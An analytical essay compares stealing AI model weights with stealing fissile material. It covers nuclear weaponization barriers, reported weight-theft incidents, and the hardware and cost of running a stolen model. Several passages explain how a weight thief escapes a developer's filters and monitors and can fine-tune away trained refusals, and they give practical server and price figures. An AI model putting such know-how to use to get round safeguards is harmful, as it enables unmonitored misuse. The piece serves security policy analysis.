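# Using stolen AI model weights compared with building a weapon from stolen fissile material

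## What does a thief hold after stealing fissile material, and after stealing model weights?

Fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain the explosive chain reaction of a nuclear weapon. Model weights are the numbers, stored as computer files, that hold a trained AI model's abilities. Producing either one takes a great deal of money and specialized equipment, but the result is compact enough to steal. Both thefts worry security specialists because the thief avoids the expense of production.

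A thief who steals uranium still has to build a bomb from it, which is a project in itself. A thief who steals model weights needs suitable computers to run them, and may need to train the model further if the developer trained it to refuse certain requests. Several writers on AI security therefore treat stealing the weights as nearly the last step.

### Fissile material

Nuclear weapons get their energy from fission, in which neutrons split the nuclei of uranium or plutonium atoms. Each split releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Natural uranium can't be used in a weapon because too little of it is uranium-235, the variety a weapon needs. *Fissile Materials Basics* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2009) says the share is only about 0.7 percent, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The two behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate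 them by a tiny difference in mass. One method is to turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in centrifuges. *Nuclear Weapons 101*, from Columbia University's K1 Project, describes repeating this thousands of times across thousands of machines.

Highly enriched uranium is at least 20 percent uranium-235. Ordinary reactor fuel is 3.5 to 5 percent, and weapons-grade uranium is usually 90 percent or more. But the Union of Concerned Scientists says that any highly enriched uranium could be used in a weapon, given enough of it and enough expertise.

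Plutonium barely occurs in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium absorbs neutrons, and a producer then has to separate it from the spent fuel. The chemistry is easier than uranium enrichment because plutonium and uranium are different elements, but spent fuel is intensely radioactive, so the work requires heavy shielding and remote handling.

According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the world held about 1,250 metric tons of highly enriched uranium and 550 metric tons of separated plutonium in 2024. A bomb needs very little of that. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs inspections and record checks, known as safeguards, that are meant to catch states diverting nuclear material to weapons. It plans them around a "significant quantity", the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". That is 8 kilograms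 of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The world's separated plutonium comes to almost 69,000 significant quantities. Each state is responsible for protecting this material from theft, and the IAEA has no legal authority over that protection.

Most of the money spent on the first atomic bombs went to making the fissile material. According to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, the project had cost $1.89 billion by the end of 1945. About 84 percent of that went to Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium, and Hanford, which produced plutonium. About 4 percent went to Los Alamos, which designed and built the bombs.

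A thief with the material still has a lot of work to do. Four percent of the Manhattan Project's cost was $74 million, or about $845 million in 1996 dollars. Some of that went into finding out for the first time how to make such a bomb, which a later builder wouldn't have to pay for again, but the rest of the work remains. Weaponization, meaning everything between holding fissile material and holding a device that will explode, includes turning the material into metal parts of the right shape, making the non-nuclear components and assembling the device. A gun-type weapon slams two pieces of highly enriched uranium together, while an implosion weapon squeezes a sphere of material rapidly and evenly from all sides. A non-state group would more plausibly attempt a crude nuclear device, which is heavy, unsafe and unreliable, than anything resembling a military warhead.

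The IAEA also publishes estimates of "conversion time", the time needed to turn nuclear material into a weapon's metal parts, which range from about a week to a year depending on the starting material. These estimates cover only part of the time from theft to bomb, because they leave out transport and final assembly. They also assume that the builder already has every necessary facility, has rehearsed the processes with substitute materials, and has made and tested all the non-nuclear parts. Those assumptions fit a well-prepared state much better than a gang that has stolen some material.

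### Model weights

A current AI model is a network of simple processing units, and a weight is the strength of one connection between two of them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers find good values for the weights. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, the model processes a very large amount of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. This takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips and lasts weeks or months.

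Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works, usually on a much smaller and more selective set of examples. It can make the model better at a particular task or teach it to refuse harmful requests. It costs far less than the original training. Bengio and colleagues cite a reported figure of about $10,000 for fine-tuning DeepSeek's V3 model. Inference is running a trained model to get output from it, and inference compute is the hardware and time this takes.

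Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of what that money buys ends up in the weights. RAND (2024), in a report on securing weights, called them the "culmination" of everything that training requires, including computing power, data and improvements in algorithms. It cited OpenAI's GPT-4, with a reported training cost of $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra, at nearly $200 million. Anyone reproducing such weights without stealing them would need all of those inputs again.

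Like uranium and plutonium, weights are a portable product that embodies most of the expense, but they can also be copied. Stolen plutonium is missing from its owner's stock and the police may get it back, whereas a thief who takes weights leaves the developer's file untouched and can duplicate the stolen copy without limit. Bengio and colleagues stress that no one can recall the weights of an open-weight model, which its developer has published for anyone to download. The same is true of stolen weights once the thief has passed them on.

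### Where the claim comes from

RAND chose to study weights, rather than training data or source code, partly because it judged that an attacker who had them could abuse the model without restrictions or monitoring. It called this "eminently feasible", with "only two prerequisites." The first is the computing power to run the model, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). The second is the model's architecture, the structure that the developer fixes before training. RAND considered the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because it is a small amount of information that many employees must know, and thought that an attacker might be able to infer it from the weights anyway.

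RAND converts its token price to "roughly $0.0065 per word", which must be a slip for a thousand words. More important, a price per token doesn't include how much hardware a thief must get before running the model at all. Bengio and colleagues report that since RAND made its estimate in 2024, gains in ability have come increasingly from letting models compute for longer when they answer, so a thief who wants a current model's full performance has to pay for more inference than one would expect from RAND's figure.

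Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, went further in an interview that August, Rodriguez and Harris's *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024). Nevo added some understanding of machine learning to the list of what a thief still needs, but called all of these needs "fairly small potatoes" next to producing the weights. The developer can't monitor a thief who runs the model independently, and the thief can fine-tune away any restraint the developer trained in, which leaves "almost nothing to stop an actor" who wants to abuse the model.

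The strongest form of the claim is that stealing weights is nearly the last step on the way to harm, while stealing fissile material is one step among several.

Within months, others were relying on the AI half of the comparison. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced AI, calls access to the weights "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself", and argues that the danger of theft by a foreign state justifies requiring approval before training starts. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) builds a scenario for the US government around a stolen model. It quotes a passage in which Nevo and colleagues say that the full model can be run for a tiny fraction of its training cost in "some (though not all) cases". That qualification was missing from the later interview.

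*Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) uses the same reasoning to explain an Anthropic policy that required the company to make theft by non-state attackers unlikely before it trained or stored models above a certain level of danger. If such weights leaked, an attacker could fine-tune the model to bring out its most harmful abilities, including help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The leak would be harmless only if the developer had safety training that no future technique could undo, and none existed.

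*Certified Safe* slightly overstates the equivalence. A company that has trained a model also has the staff, data and code to train the next one, and a thief of the weights gets none of these. Lacking them matters a lot in a long economic or military competition, although Nevo thought a theft might still give the thief years of advantage. It hardly matters for a single catastrophic misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has released a better one.

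### The record of weight thefts

Almost no public cases exist to test any of this against. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though they noted other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. RAND had earlier counted at least one permanent leak, and perhaps a second, of a model that then ranked among the best. The models were Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. The two counts are compatible because the press reports RAND cites describe leaks, not break-ins.

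Two incidents in 2026 came closer. In July an autonomous AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and mentions no stolen weights.

The other case is less clear-cut. Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 business customers, discovered on October 6 that someone was misusing its internal credentials. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) reports that the company at first detected no access to customers' models or datasets. On October 24 intruders got into its development machines through an outside cloud provider. On November 9 the company acknowledged that the early October breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed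 Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) states explicitly that these included the unfinished weights of a few customers' models.

This may be the first confirmed case of criminals getting access to private weights, but it is a poor example of the theft that RAND had in mind. The models were unfinished and belonged to customers of a hosting firm. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that at least one customer, the software company Notion, had been using Fireworks to run open-weight models. The intruders may therefore have found little that they couldn't have downloaded legally. They also seem to have been after something other than weights, since Fireworks linked the attack to a wave of crime in which gangs steal access to AI models and resell it, leaving the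 victim with the computing bill.

As of early December 2026, no leading developer had confirmed the theft of a finished model's weights. This is weak evidence that none have been stolen, because a thief who copies weights leaves the originals in place, and capable intruders can stay hidden for a long time. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo gave the example of the SolarWinds hack, in which a group believed to work for Russian intelligence had undetected access to its victims, including Microsoft, for about 14 months.

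### Acquire, make usable, use

Both thefts fit on one sequence.

| Step | Fissile material | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Acquire | Take enough material for a device, without enriching uranium or separating plutonium | Copy the files, without training a model |
| Make usable | Weaponization: make the metal parts and the non-nuclear components, then assemble a device | Obtain inference compute and the architecture; fine-tune away safeguards that are in the way |
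| Use | Bring the device to its target and set it off | Run the model and act on its output |

A downstream barrier is any obstacle in the second or third row, which a thief must still overcome after the theft and before doing harm. The main downstream barrier in the nuclear case is weaponization, which exists without anyone having to design or defend it.

In the AI case, developers have to build the barriers themselves. They protect models with several layers of safeguards, or measures against misuse, that an attacker must get through one after another, an approach engineers call defense in depth. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a model trained to refuse harmful requests, with one filter on what users send in, another on what comes out, and monitors on the traffic. A thief who copies the weights also copies the trained refusals, but not the filters and monitors, which run on the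 developer's own systems. A single theft can therefore defeat most of the layers at once, which makes protecting the weights themselves especially important. RAND grades this protection by the attackers it can withstand, on a scale of security levels from SL1 to SL5.

RAND's two prerequisites belong in the second row of the table because an attacker needs them to run the model freely. They don't cover the third row, where the weights thief may be worse placed than someone with a finished bomb. The bomb has to reach its target and go off. A running model produces text, code or actions on a computer, and how much more the thief must do to cause serious harm depends on the kind of harm. An attack on a company's network can start from the machine running the model, but a biological weapon still has to be made in a laboratory.

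## How hard is it to turn stolen fissile material into a weapon?

No terrorist group has built a nuclear weapon and, as far as anyone knows, none has held enough fissile material to try. The evidence on how hard weaponization would be for a thief is therefore indirect. It consists mostly of the opinions of weapons experts, a few exercises in which beginners designed a bomb on paper, and the failures of two well-funded groups. The evidence on states is better. In repeated estimates, US agencies have put the time Iran would need to turn the uranium it holds into a bomb at about three months to a year.

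### The stages of the work

A thief may have to convert the stolen material into metal before shaping it, making the other parts and assembling the device. Bunn and Wier (2006), in *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction*, point out that the nuclear industry commonly keeps its material in other chemical forms. They consider conversion an extra difficulty, but one that a capable group could probably overcome.

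Highly enriched uranium allows a simpler device than plutonium does. In a gun-type weapon, the chain reaction must not start until the two pieces of material have met. Plutonium atoms split spontaneously so often that stray neutrons would start the reaction while the pieces were still approaching, and the device would blow itself apart with little effect. A builder with plutonium therefore has to attempt an implosion weapon, which Bunn and Wier consider significantly harder. An inexperienced group would struggle to predict whether its implosion design worked, and might need trial explosions without nuclear material, which could expose the group. Someone building a gun-type weapon can be fairly confident that it will work without any test.

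Bunn and Wier still see a risk in stolen plutonium. Very few groups could both steal a large amount of nuclear material and build even the simpler device, but Bunn and Wier suspect that a good share of those few could also build a crude implosion device.

The difficulty also depends on how good the weapon has to be. A terrorist group could settle for a crude device that travels by truck or boat. Bunn and Wier think that people who call the task impossible usually have a military weapon in mind, which has to fit on a missile or an aircraft. (Stealing a finished weapon would spare the thief most of this work, though many have electronic locks.)

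### The IAEA's conversion times

The best-known official figures for any of these stages are the IAEA's conversion times. The 2022 edition of the agency's safeguards glossary lists four ranges, depending on the builder's starting material.

| Starting material | Time to finished metal parts |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days |
| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | 1 to 3 weeks |
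| Either one inside irradiated reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 3 to 12 months |

The second range also covers mixtures and scrap, which tend towards the three-week end. Only the first two rows matter much to a thief of fissile material. The third row requires a plant that can separate plutonium or uranium from intensely radioactive fuel. The fourth row includes enrichment, which the thief has avoided by stealing.

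The IAEA's conversion times of a week or two assume a fully prepared builder and leave out transport and final assembly, so they don't cover the whole time from theft to bomb. The IAEA makes this pessimistic assumption because it uses the figures to decide how quickly its inspectors must notice that a state has diverted material, and it can't rule out that the state has everything ready. If the inspectors relied on estimates of each state's actual competence, they would sometimes underestimate it and arrive too late.

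For a terrorist group, the IAEA's figures are a lower bound. A group that had prepared nothing would need time to find the right people, settle on a design, and make and test the other parts, in addition to the IAEA's week or more. That could take years, or the group might never manage it. The IAEA doesn't try to estimate how long this preparation would take or whether it would succeed.

The significant quantities (8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235) are planning figures too. They allow for the material a builder would lose in conversion and manufacture, and the IAEA warns against confusing them with critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction. An inexperienced builder who lost more than the IAEA assumes would need to steal more than these amounts.

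Under the IAEA's assumptions, a group can also do much of the work of weaponization before the theft. Designing a device and making its non-nuclear parts require no fissile material, and a builder can rehearse the metalwork with substitutes. Only the work on the real material and the final assembly have to wait. Weaponization is therefore only partly a barrier after the theft. If a group did most of it in advance, the authorities would have much less time to recover the stolen material than if the group had started from scratch.

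### Is making the material 90 percent of the difficulty?

Bunn and Wier base their argument on a 1998 US Defense Department estimate that attributed 90 percent of the overall difficulty of making a nuclear weapon to producing the material. The department noted that more than 90 percent of the Manhattan Project's budget had gone to producing it. Brookings puts the share slightly lower. Bunn and Wier find it "virtually inconceivable" that a terrorist group could enrich uranium or produce plutonium by itself, but a group that steals the material avoids that step. They still think a nuclear attack would be among the hardest things a terrorist group could attempt, but they see "few grounds for confidence" that a sophisticated group with enough material would fail.

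The 90 percent is a share of what a country spends when it starts from nothing, and the remaining tenth of a national program may still be far more than a dozen people can do. Los Alamos's small share of the Manhattan Project still came to $74 million, though a crude device needn't cost nearly that much. In 1977 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment put the cost of equipment for a crude device at a fraction of a million dollars. The percentage is therefore good evidence that a thief has a much easier job than a state starting from scratch, but it doesn't show whether the thief would succeed.

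In a 1998 article that Bunn and Wier quote, the German security analyst Karl-Heinz Kamp called building even a crude weapon "extremely difficult". He pointed out that countries with vast resources, such as Iraq, had tried and failed, and he saw little reason to think a small terrorist group would do better.

Bunn and Wier reply that Kamp has confused making fissile material with making a weapon from it. Iraq spent its billions trying to make the material, which a thief wouldn't need to do. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Terrorists’ Nuclear Capabilities* lists Iraq as evidence for Kamp's side, since the country failed despite ample funding and a dedicated research team. But it also says that when UN inspectors dismantled the program in 1991, Iraq was probably still up to three years away from having enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. Iraq never reached the point at which a thief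 would begin, so Bunn and Wier are right, and Kamp's best example is mainly evidence about the difficulty of enrichment, not of building a weapon from stolen material.

John Mueller, a political scientist, has a better argument, because it doesn't depend on Iraq. *The Atomic Terrorist* (Mueller, 2008) attributes much of the difficulty to running the project. Besides machining the material and building a working weapon, the group has to recruit specialized scientists and keep the operation secret for a long time. Mueller breaks the plot into 20 steps and multiplies the odds of completing each one, which gives a chance of success below one in a million.

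Allison (2009), in *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics*, answers by citing people who had built bombs. Theodore Taylor, who designed both the smallest and the largest American atomic bombs, said that building one is "very easy" for someone with the fissile material. John Foster, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, thought the open literature contained enough information. Their opinions are good evidence about the physics but weaker evidence on Mueller's point, because Taylor never had to recruit colleagues in secret or work while the police were looking for him. What he found very easy may also be too hard for someone who has never handled the material.

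Bunn and Wier say that the technical studies suggest a team could be as small as a single al-Qaeda cell, and that the work doesn't necessarily require large fixed facilities. South Africa, for example, assembled its nuclear weapons in a building that looked like an ordinary warehouse. This is a fair answer to the claim that a group would need something like a national laboratory. But South Africa's builders had a government protecting them and could get everything they used there from a state program.

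### What beginners and experts have managed

The Office of Technology Assessment's 1977 assessment is the classic statement that a small group could succeed. The office had access to the relevant classified information and concluded that a few people who had never seen any of it "could possibly design and build a crude nuclear explosive device" of either type. At a minimum, the group would need a versatile technician and someone able to understand research literature in several fields.

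Later US government studies reached similar conclusions, some more firmly. In the same 1998 report that contains the 90 percent estimate, the Defense Department said that terrorists with fissile material could "likely" produce a device with a significant nuclear yield. All of these are expert judgments about what non-experts could do. Experts can judge well whether the physics allows a shortcut, but they may underestimate how often beginners make mistakes at steps that experts do without thinking. In 1977, the experts used "possibly" to mean that they could find no step that was sure to stop a competent group, which doesn't imply that such a group would usually succeed.

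In the 1960s, the US government tested whether beginners could design a nuclear bomb by asking two physicists fresh out of graduate school to try it using only unclassified information. They knew nothing about weapons-usable materials, nuclear weapons or explosives. One dropped out and a third replaced him. Bunn and Wier report that the physicists soon rejected a gun-type weapon because designing one would be too easy to impress future employers, and that they produced a workable design for an implosion weapon instead.

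The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that secrecy about bomb design protects anyone. If newly trained physicists could design a bomb then, with no internet and a much smaller open literature, a group with a few good physicists could presumably do it now. But the experiment ended with a design. The participants never had to convert or shape any nuclear material, and nobody detonated a device based on the design. They were also working for their own government, so they had no reason to hide.

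A Princeton undergraduate designed an implosion weapon for a course paper in the 1970s, and the physicist Freeman Dyson gave it an A before the government classified it. The paper is weak evidence of how hard it is to build a weapon, because the grade reflects only Dyson's opinion of it.

Later, when Joseph Biden chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, he asked the three US weapons laboratories whether terrorists who had the nuclear material could make a crude bomb. They said yes, and within months they had built a gun-type device with non-nuclear components that anyone could legally buy. They brought it to a secure hearing room to show the senators. The device strongly suggests that controls on specialized parts would not stop a group that had the material. But its builders were some of the most experienced weapons engineers in the world, so we can learn little from it about whether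 the people in a terrorist cell could have done the same.

Together, the exercises cover much of the task. They show that beginners can produce a design and that professionals can build the non-nuclear part of the simpler device from ordinary components. No public exercise has had beginners build anything, and they would probably have the most trouble working with the fissile material itself. That work and the difficulty of keeping a criminal project together for long enough are the main obstacles to a thief turning the material into a weapon.

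### Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, is one of the two usual examples of terrorist groups that wanted a nuclear bomb and didn't get one. According to Allison, it had $1 billion in the bank, its own chemical weapons factory and a history of serious nuclear ambitions. *The U.S.-Russia Joint Threat Assessment of Nuclear Terrorism*, by Bunn, Kuznetsov and colleagues, describes it as the only group besides al-Qaeda and the militants of the North Caucasus known to have sought nuclear weapons systematically.

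Al-Qaeda's efforts lasted longer and, from what little is public, were not very good. The Council on Foreign Relations says al-Qaeda agents tried repeatedly in the mid-1990s to buy highly enriched uranium in Africa, Europe and Russia, and failed each time. Osama bin Laden and his deputy later met two Pakistani nuclear scientists in Afghanistan to discuss nuclear weapons. In November 2001 bin Laden said he had a nuclear weapon, but US intelligence officials dismissed the claim.

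Mueller takes this history as a sign that the threat was never serious, and regards much of the evidence for al-Qaeda's program as unverified reports and failed scams. Bunn and Wier partly agree, describing the nuclear work as showing a "rather modest level of sophistication". They also mention that al-Qaeda judged its attempt to make nerve gas with its own people a waste of effort and money, which suggests it would have struggled with the harder task of building a nuclear weapon. Yet a US commission on intelligence reported in 2005 that the agencies had thought a crude device "within Al Qaeda's capabilities, if it could obtain fissile material."

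Neither al-Qaeda nor Aum is known to have held anywhere near enough material for a bomb, so neither faced the task of turning stolen material into a weapon. Their record shows that wanting a bomb and having money aren't enough to get the material. We have only hints of what they would have done with it. Al-Qaeda's nerve gas project suggests that its technical skills were poor. Aum's history suggests that it might have overcome one of Mueller's barriers, the need to avoid detection, because officials later testified that the cult made chemical weapons without appearing on "anybody's radar screen".

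It's not surprising that nobody has faced the real test of building a weapon from stolen material, since so little is known to have been stolen. Allison cites Mueller's own count of known thefts of highly enriched uranium over ten years, which came to less than 16 pounds (about 7 kilograms). That is under a third of a significant quantity, even if all of it had been uranium-235. The true total must be higher, because in nearly all the cases where police seized stolen uranium or plutonium, the owner had never noticed the loss, and other thefts may remain undiscovered.

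The absence of an attack so far is evidence against some of the more alarming forecasts. In 2007 the weapons designer Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20 percent a year. At a constant 20 percent, the chance of reaching late 2026 without one would have been less than 2 percent. In 2004 Allison put the odds of a nuclear attack on a great city within a decade at better than even if governments did no more than they were already doing. But these forecasts combine the difficulty of stealing the material with the difficulty of using it, so we can't tell from two decades without an attack which difficulty has done more to prevent one.

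### How long would Iran need?

Iran is the best current example of a state that has highly enriched uranium but no bomb. *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026) reports the IAEA's estimate that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent when Israel and the United States started bombing its nuclear sites in June 2025. That is enough for ten weapons if Iran enriches it further, since at 60 percent it contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, a little over ten times the significant quantity of 25 kilograms.

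In May 2025, before that war, the Defense Intelligence Agency thought Iran would probably need less than a week to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). Estimates for the whole process of making a weapon were much longer. The more recent ones come from anonymous sources in the Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, a Reuters story from May 2026.

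| When | Source of the estimate | What it covers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | US intelligence | Weaponization | About a year |
| April 2022 | State Department official | Weaponization | About a year |
| March 2023 | General Mark Milley | "An actual nuclear weapon" | Several months |
| Before June 2025 | US intelligence | Enrichment and weaponization | 3 to 6 months |
| After June 2025, unchanged in May 2026 | US intelligence | Enrichment and weaponization | 9 months to a year |

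If enrichment took less than a week of the three to six months in the fourth row, weaponization accounted for more than 90 percent of the time Iran still needed. This is consistent with the Defense Department's claim that 90 percent of the difficulty lies in the material, because Iran had already spent decades and a great deal of money reaching that point. Weaponization is nearly all that remains for a state that has done that work, or for a thief who has avoided it by stealing the material.

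The last row is harder to interpret. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, so some of the added time must be for enriching uranium elsewhere. Some may also reflect the loss of people. David Albright, a former UN nuclear inspector, said that Israel's killing of Iranian scientists had made it less certain that Iran could build a bomb that worked as intended. He said, "Knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed." The distinction also applies to terrorist groups, which could find the knowledge in libraries, as the 1960s physicists did, but would need practice to learn how to handle and shape the material.

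Iran also shows how much time preparation can add to the IAEA's conversion times. A fully prepared builder starting from a pure uranium compound would need one to three weeks to finish the metal parts. US agencies estimated that Iran would need months, or a year, because it wasn't fully prepared. The Congressional Research Service says that IAEA reports suggest Iran has neither a viable weapon design nor a suitable detonation system, and that it may have too little experience of producing uranium metal. The State Department official estimated that the "fastest reasonable path" to closing such gaps would take a year, even though Iran had a large nuclear industry and had worked on a weapon until 2003.

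These numbers don't apply directly to a terrorist group. The US estimates are for an implosion device good enough to test, and a group with plenty of highly enriched uranium would probably try to build something simpler. But Iran has trained people, laboratories and control of its own territory, and a group would have few of these. We can't tell from the estimates whether the easier technical task would make up for the group's much weaker means.

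These estimates also describe what Iran could do, and it may not have been trying to build a weapon. US intelligence believes that Iran halted its weapons program in 2003, and the IAEA had no credible sign of a coordinated weapons program in June 2025. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *US and Israel said Iran’s nuclear weapons research was a reason for war* (2026) called the political decision to build a weapon the most critical step, and by all accounts Iran's leaders hadn't made that decision.

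By October 2026, the Congressional Research Service described Iran's current timeline for weaponization as "unclear." Iran's foreign minister said in March that the enriched uranium was under rubble and that there was "no plan" to recover it. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran had still not let inspectors back into any of the sites bombed in June 2025 by mid-November, so the IAEA can't check where the uranium is.

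### How large is the barrier?

For a state that holds the material, weaponization is mostly a delay. The estimates for Iran range from a few months to a year, for a country with a serious nuclear industry and some unfinished weapons work. A state that had secretly prepared everything else could finish in weeks, and the IAEA plans for this case. Other governments may be able to use the delay to respond, but if they do nothing, a determined state will probably get its bomb.

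Building a weapon would be much harder for a terrorist group, and most groups would probably fail with either material. A well-organized group with capable physicists, skilled technicians and enough highly enriched uranium might succeed, though its chances would be worse with plutonium. Bunn and colleagues call success "plausible" for a technically sophisticated group, which seems about right. Kamp and Mueller are right that the work is hard, but they haven't shown that it is prohibitively hard, and the studies since 1977 give good reason to doubt that it is. Nor has anyone shown that a group could do it. There is no case of terrorists who had enough material and tried, so any precise probability of success would be a guess.

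It would be reckless to leave uranium poorly guarded because a weapon is hard to build, so US rules for sites with enough material for a bomb aim to keep intruders out altogether. Still, the difficulty makes stolen material useless to most of the people who might get hold of it, and it gives the police some time to find those who could use it.

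## What does it take to run a stolen model?

Someone who has copied a model's weight files needs a description of the model's architecture, software that can run it, enough suitable chips, electricity, and the skill to put these together. Most of these are free or can be rented. One server, rented for a little over $1,000 a day, can run a model with a trillion weights. The main obstacle is whatever the developer has kept secret about how the model is built, and no public case shows how long that would delay a thief.

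### What a thief needs besides the weights

A weight file holds labeled blocks of numbers. To produce an answer from them, a computer has to do the right arithmetic in the right order, which depends on the model's architecture.

vLLM, a free program for running models, cannot fully support a new model until the model's developer has settled the final weights, the configuration, the tokenizer and the "serving semantics" (vLLM, 2026). The configuration records settings such as the number of layers, and the tokenizer converts text into tokens and back. The serving semantics cover the exact format in which the model expects messages and produces its answers. A thief needs all four, and the last three are tiny compared with the weights.

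| Requirement | Where a thief could get it |
|---|---|
| Architecture and configuration | Secret for closed models. A thief could steal the code or documents, ask an insider, or work some of it out from the weights |
| Tokenizer and message format | Small files and code that the developer holds |
| Software to run the model | Free programs, which may need changes for an unfamiliar architecture. The developer's own version is secret |
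| Chips | For rent or sale |
| Power and cooling | Included in the price of rented chips |
| Operating skill | Common among engineers who run open-weight models. The developer's own tuning is secret |

The thief doesn't need the training data, or any account of how the developer put it together, to run the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full data recipe, yet outsiders run such models.

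### Memory, computation and cost

The number of chips a thief needs depends mainly on memory. AI chips, or accelerators, work at full speed only on weights held in their own fast memory, so the thief needs enough chips to hold the whole model. Nvidia's H200 has 141 GB of this memory, according to Lenovo Press, and a standard server contains eight H200s.

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 GB. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 GB of GPU memory, which is enough to load the model and leaves 16 GB per chip for the software and the model's running record of the text it is processing. Many developers now store each parameter in half a byte, which cuts the model to 500 GB. This usually reduces accuracy somewhat unless the developer trained the model to work at that precision.

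Amazon's cloud business rents these servers by the hour. In August 2026, its *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed eight H200s at $47.76 an hour. The table applies that price to whole servers and includes Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026.

| Model | Size of weights | Fewest H200s | Servers | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters, half a byte each | 500 GB | 4 | 1 | $1,146 |
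| 1 trillion, one byte each | 1,000 GB | 8 | 1 | $1,146 |
| Kimi K3: 2.8 trillion, about half a byte each | 1,561 GB | 12 | 2 | $2,292 |
| 5 trillion, half a byte each | 2,500 GB | 18 | 3 | $3,439 |
| 5 trillion, one byte each | 5,000 GB | 36 | 5 | $5,731 |

These prices are probably a little low by now. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) shows that AWS had raised the price of the older H100 chip by 15 percent in most of its US regions since August. If the H200 price rose as much, the one-server model costs about $1,300 a day to run. Other companies charge much less than AWS, and the cheapest H100 that IntuitionLabs found was $1.49 an hour, a quarter of the AWS rate.

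The main uncertainty is the size of the stolen model, because developers of closed frontier models don't disclose their parameter counts. RAND's statement that GPT-4 took up terabytes came from an interview with George Hotz, an outsider who runs a hardware company. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact size. A model of 20 trillion parameters at one byte each would need 18 servers, at about $21,000 a day. Running the five-trillion-parameter model on five servers for a year would cost about $2.1 million, around 1 percent of the hundreds of millions that Bengio and colleagues estimate for developing a leading system.

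Computation is a smaller problem than memory for anyone running a single copy. Producing one token takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter the model uses. Most very large models are divided into many parts, called experts, and use only a few of them for any one token. Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, which takes about 64 billion operations. Eight H200s can in theory do almost 16,000 trillion operations a second at one-byte precision, enough to produce about 247,000 tokens.

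A single conversation doesn't get close to that, because the chips also have to read the active weights from memory for every token. For Kimi K2.5 at one byte per parameter, that is 32 GB per token. The eight chips together can read 38.4 terabytes a second, which caps a single conversation at about 1,200 tokens a second. A server handles many conversations at once partly so that each read can serve more than one of them.

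Actual speeds can be far lower still. A user on Moonshot AI's page at the model-sharing site Hugging Face reported running Kimi K3 on two servers with a total of 16 H200s. The model produced 16.8 tokens a second for one request and about 147 in total for 54 simultaneous requests. The cloud company Hyperstack says Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so at 147 tokens a second the chips were using about 0.1 percent of their rated one-byte speed.

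At that rate, the two servers would produce almost 13 million tokens a day for $2,292, or about 18 cents per thousand tokens, which is 36 times RAND's 2024 figure of half a cent. RAND's price is realistic for a busy, well-tuned installation. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports more than 2,000 tokens a second per chip from newer hardware set up for maximum output. At AWS's rate for comparable chips, that is about a fifth of a cent per thousand tokens. A thief running one improvised copy would pay far more per token than the developer does. That price would ruin a business, but it hardly matters to someone who wants a few million tokens for a single purpose.

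A thief who can't get a server can run the model much more slowly on a smaller computer. Willison (March 2026) described a report of Kimi K2.5 running on a laptop with 96 GB of memory, which fetched the experts (parts of the model) needed for each token from disk. Kimi K3 is harder to run this way. 0dev's *Running the 2.8T Kimi-k3 Model Locally via llama.cpp* summarizes one user's attempt on a powerful workstation, which produced 0.23 tokens a second. That is about 15,000 words a day, many of which Kimi K3 uses for reasoning before it answers. This would be too slow for most work, but it might be enough for someone who has a few important questions and can wait for the answers.

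### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

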